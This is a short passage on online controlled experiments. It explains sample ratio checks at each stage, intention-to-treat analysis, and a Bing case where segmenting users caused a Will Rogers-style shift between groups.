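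*Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) recommends running the check at each stage between assigning users and showing them the change. It also recommends analysing everyone who reached the point just before the versions diverged, whether or not the new version loaded properly. This is the same idea as intention-to-treat in medicine.

The check compares numbers of users, so it can miss a change that drives away one kind of user and attracts as many of another. Dmitriev and colleagues found a related problem when they divided Bing users by whether they had seen a certain kind of link. Sessions per user rose in both groups but not overall, because the new version had moved some users from one group to the other, as in the Will Rogers phenomenon. The shift was visible in the number of users in each group, which no longer matched the split between the two versions.
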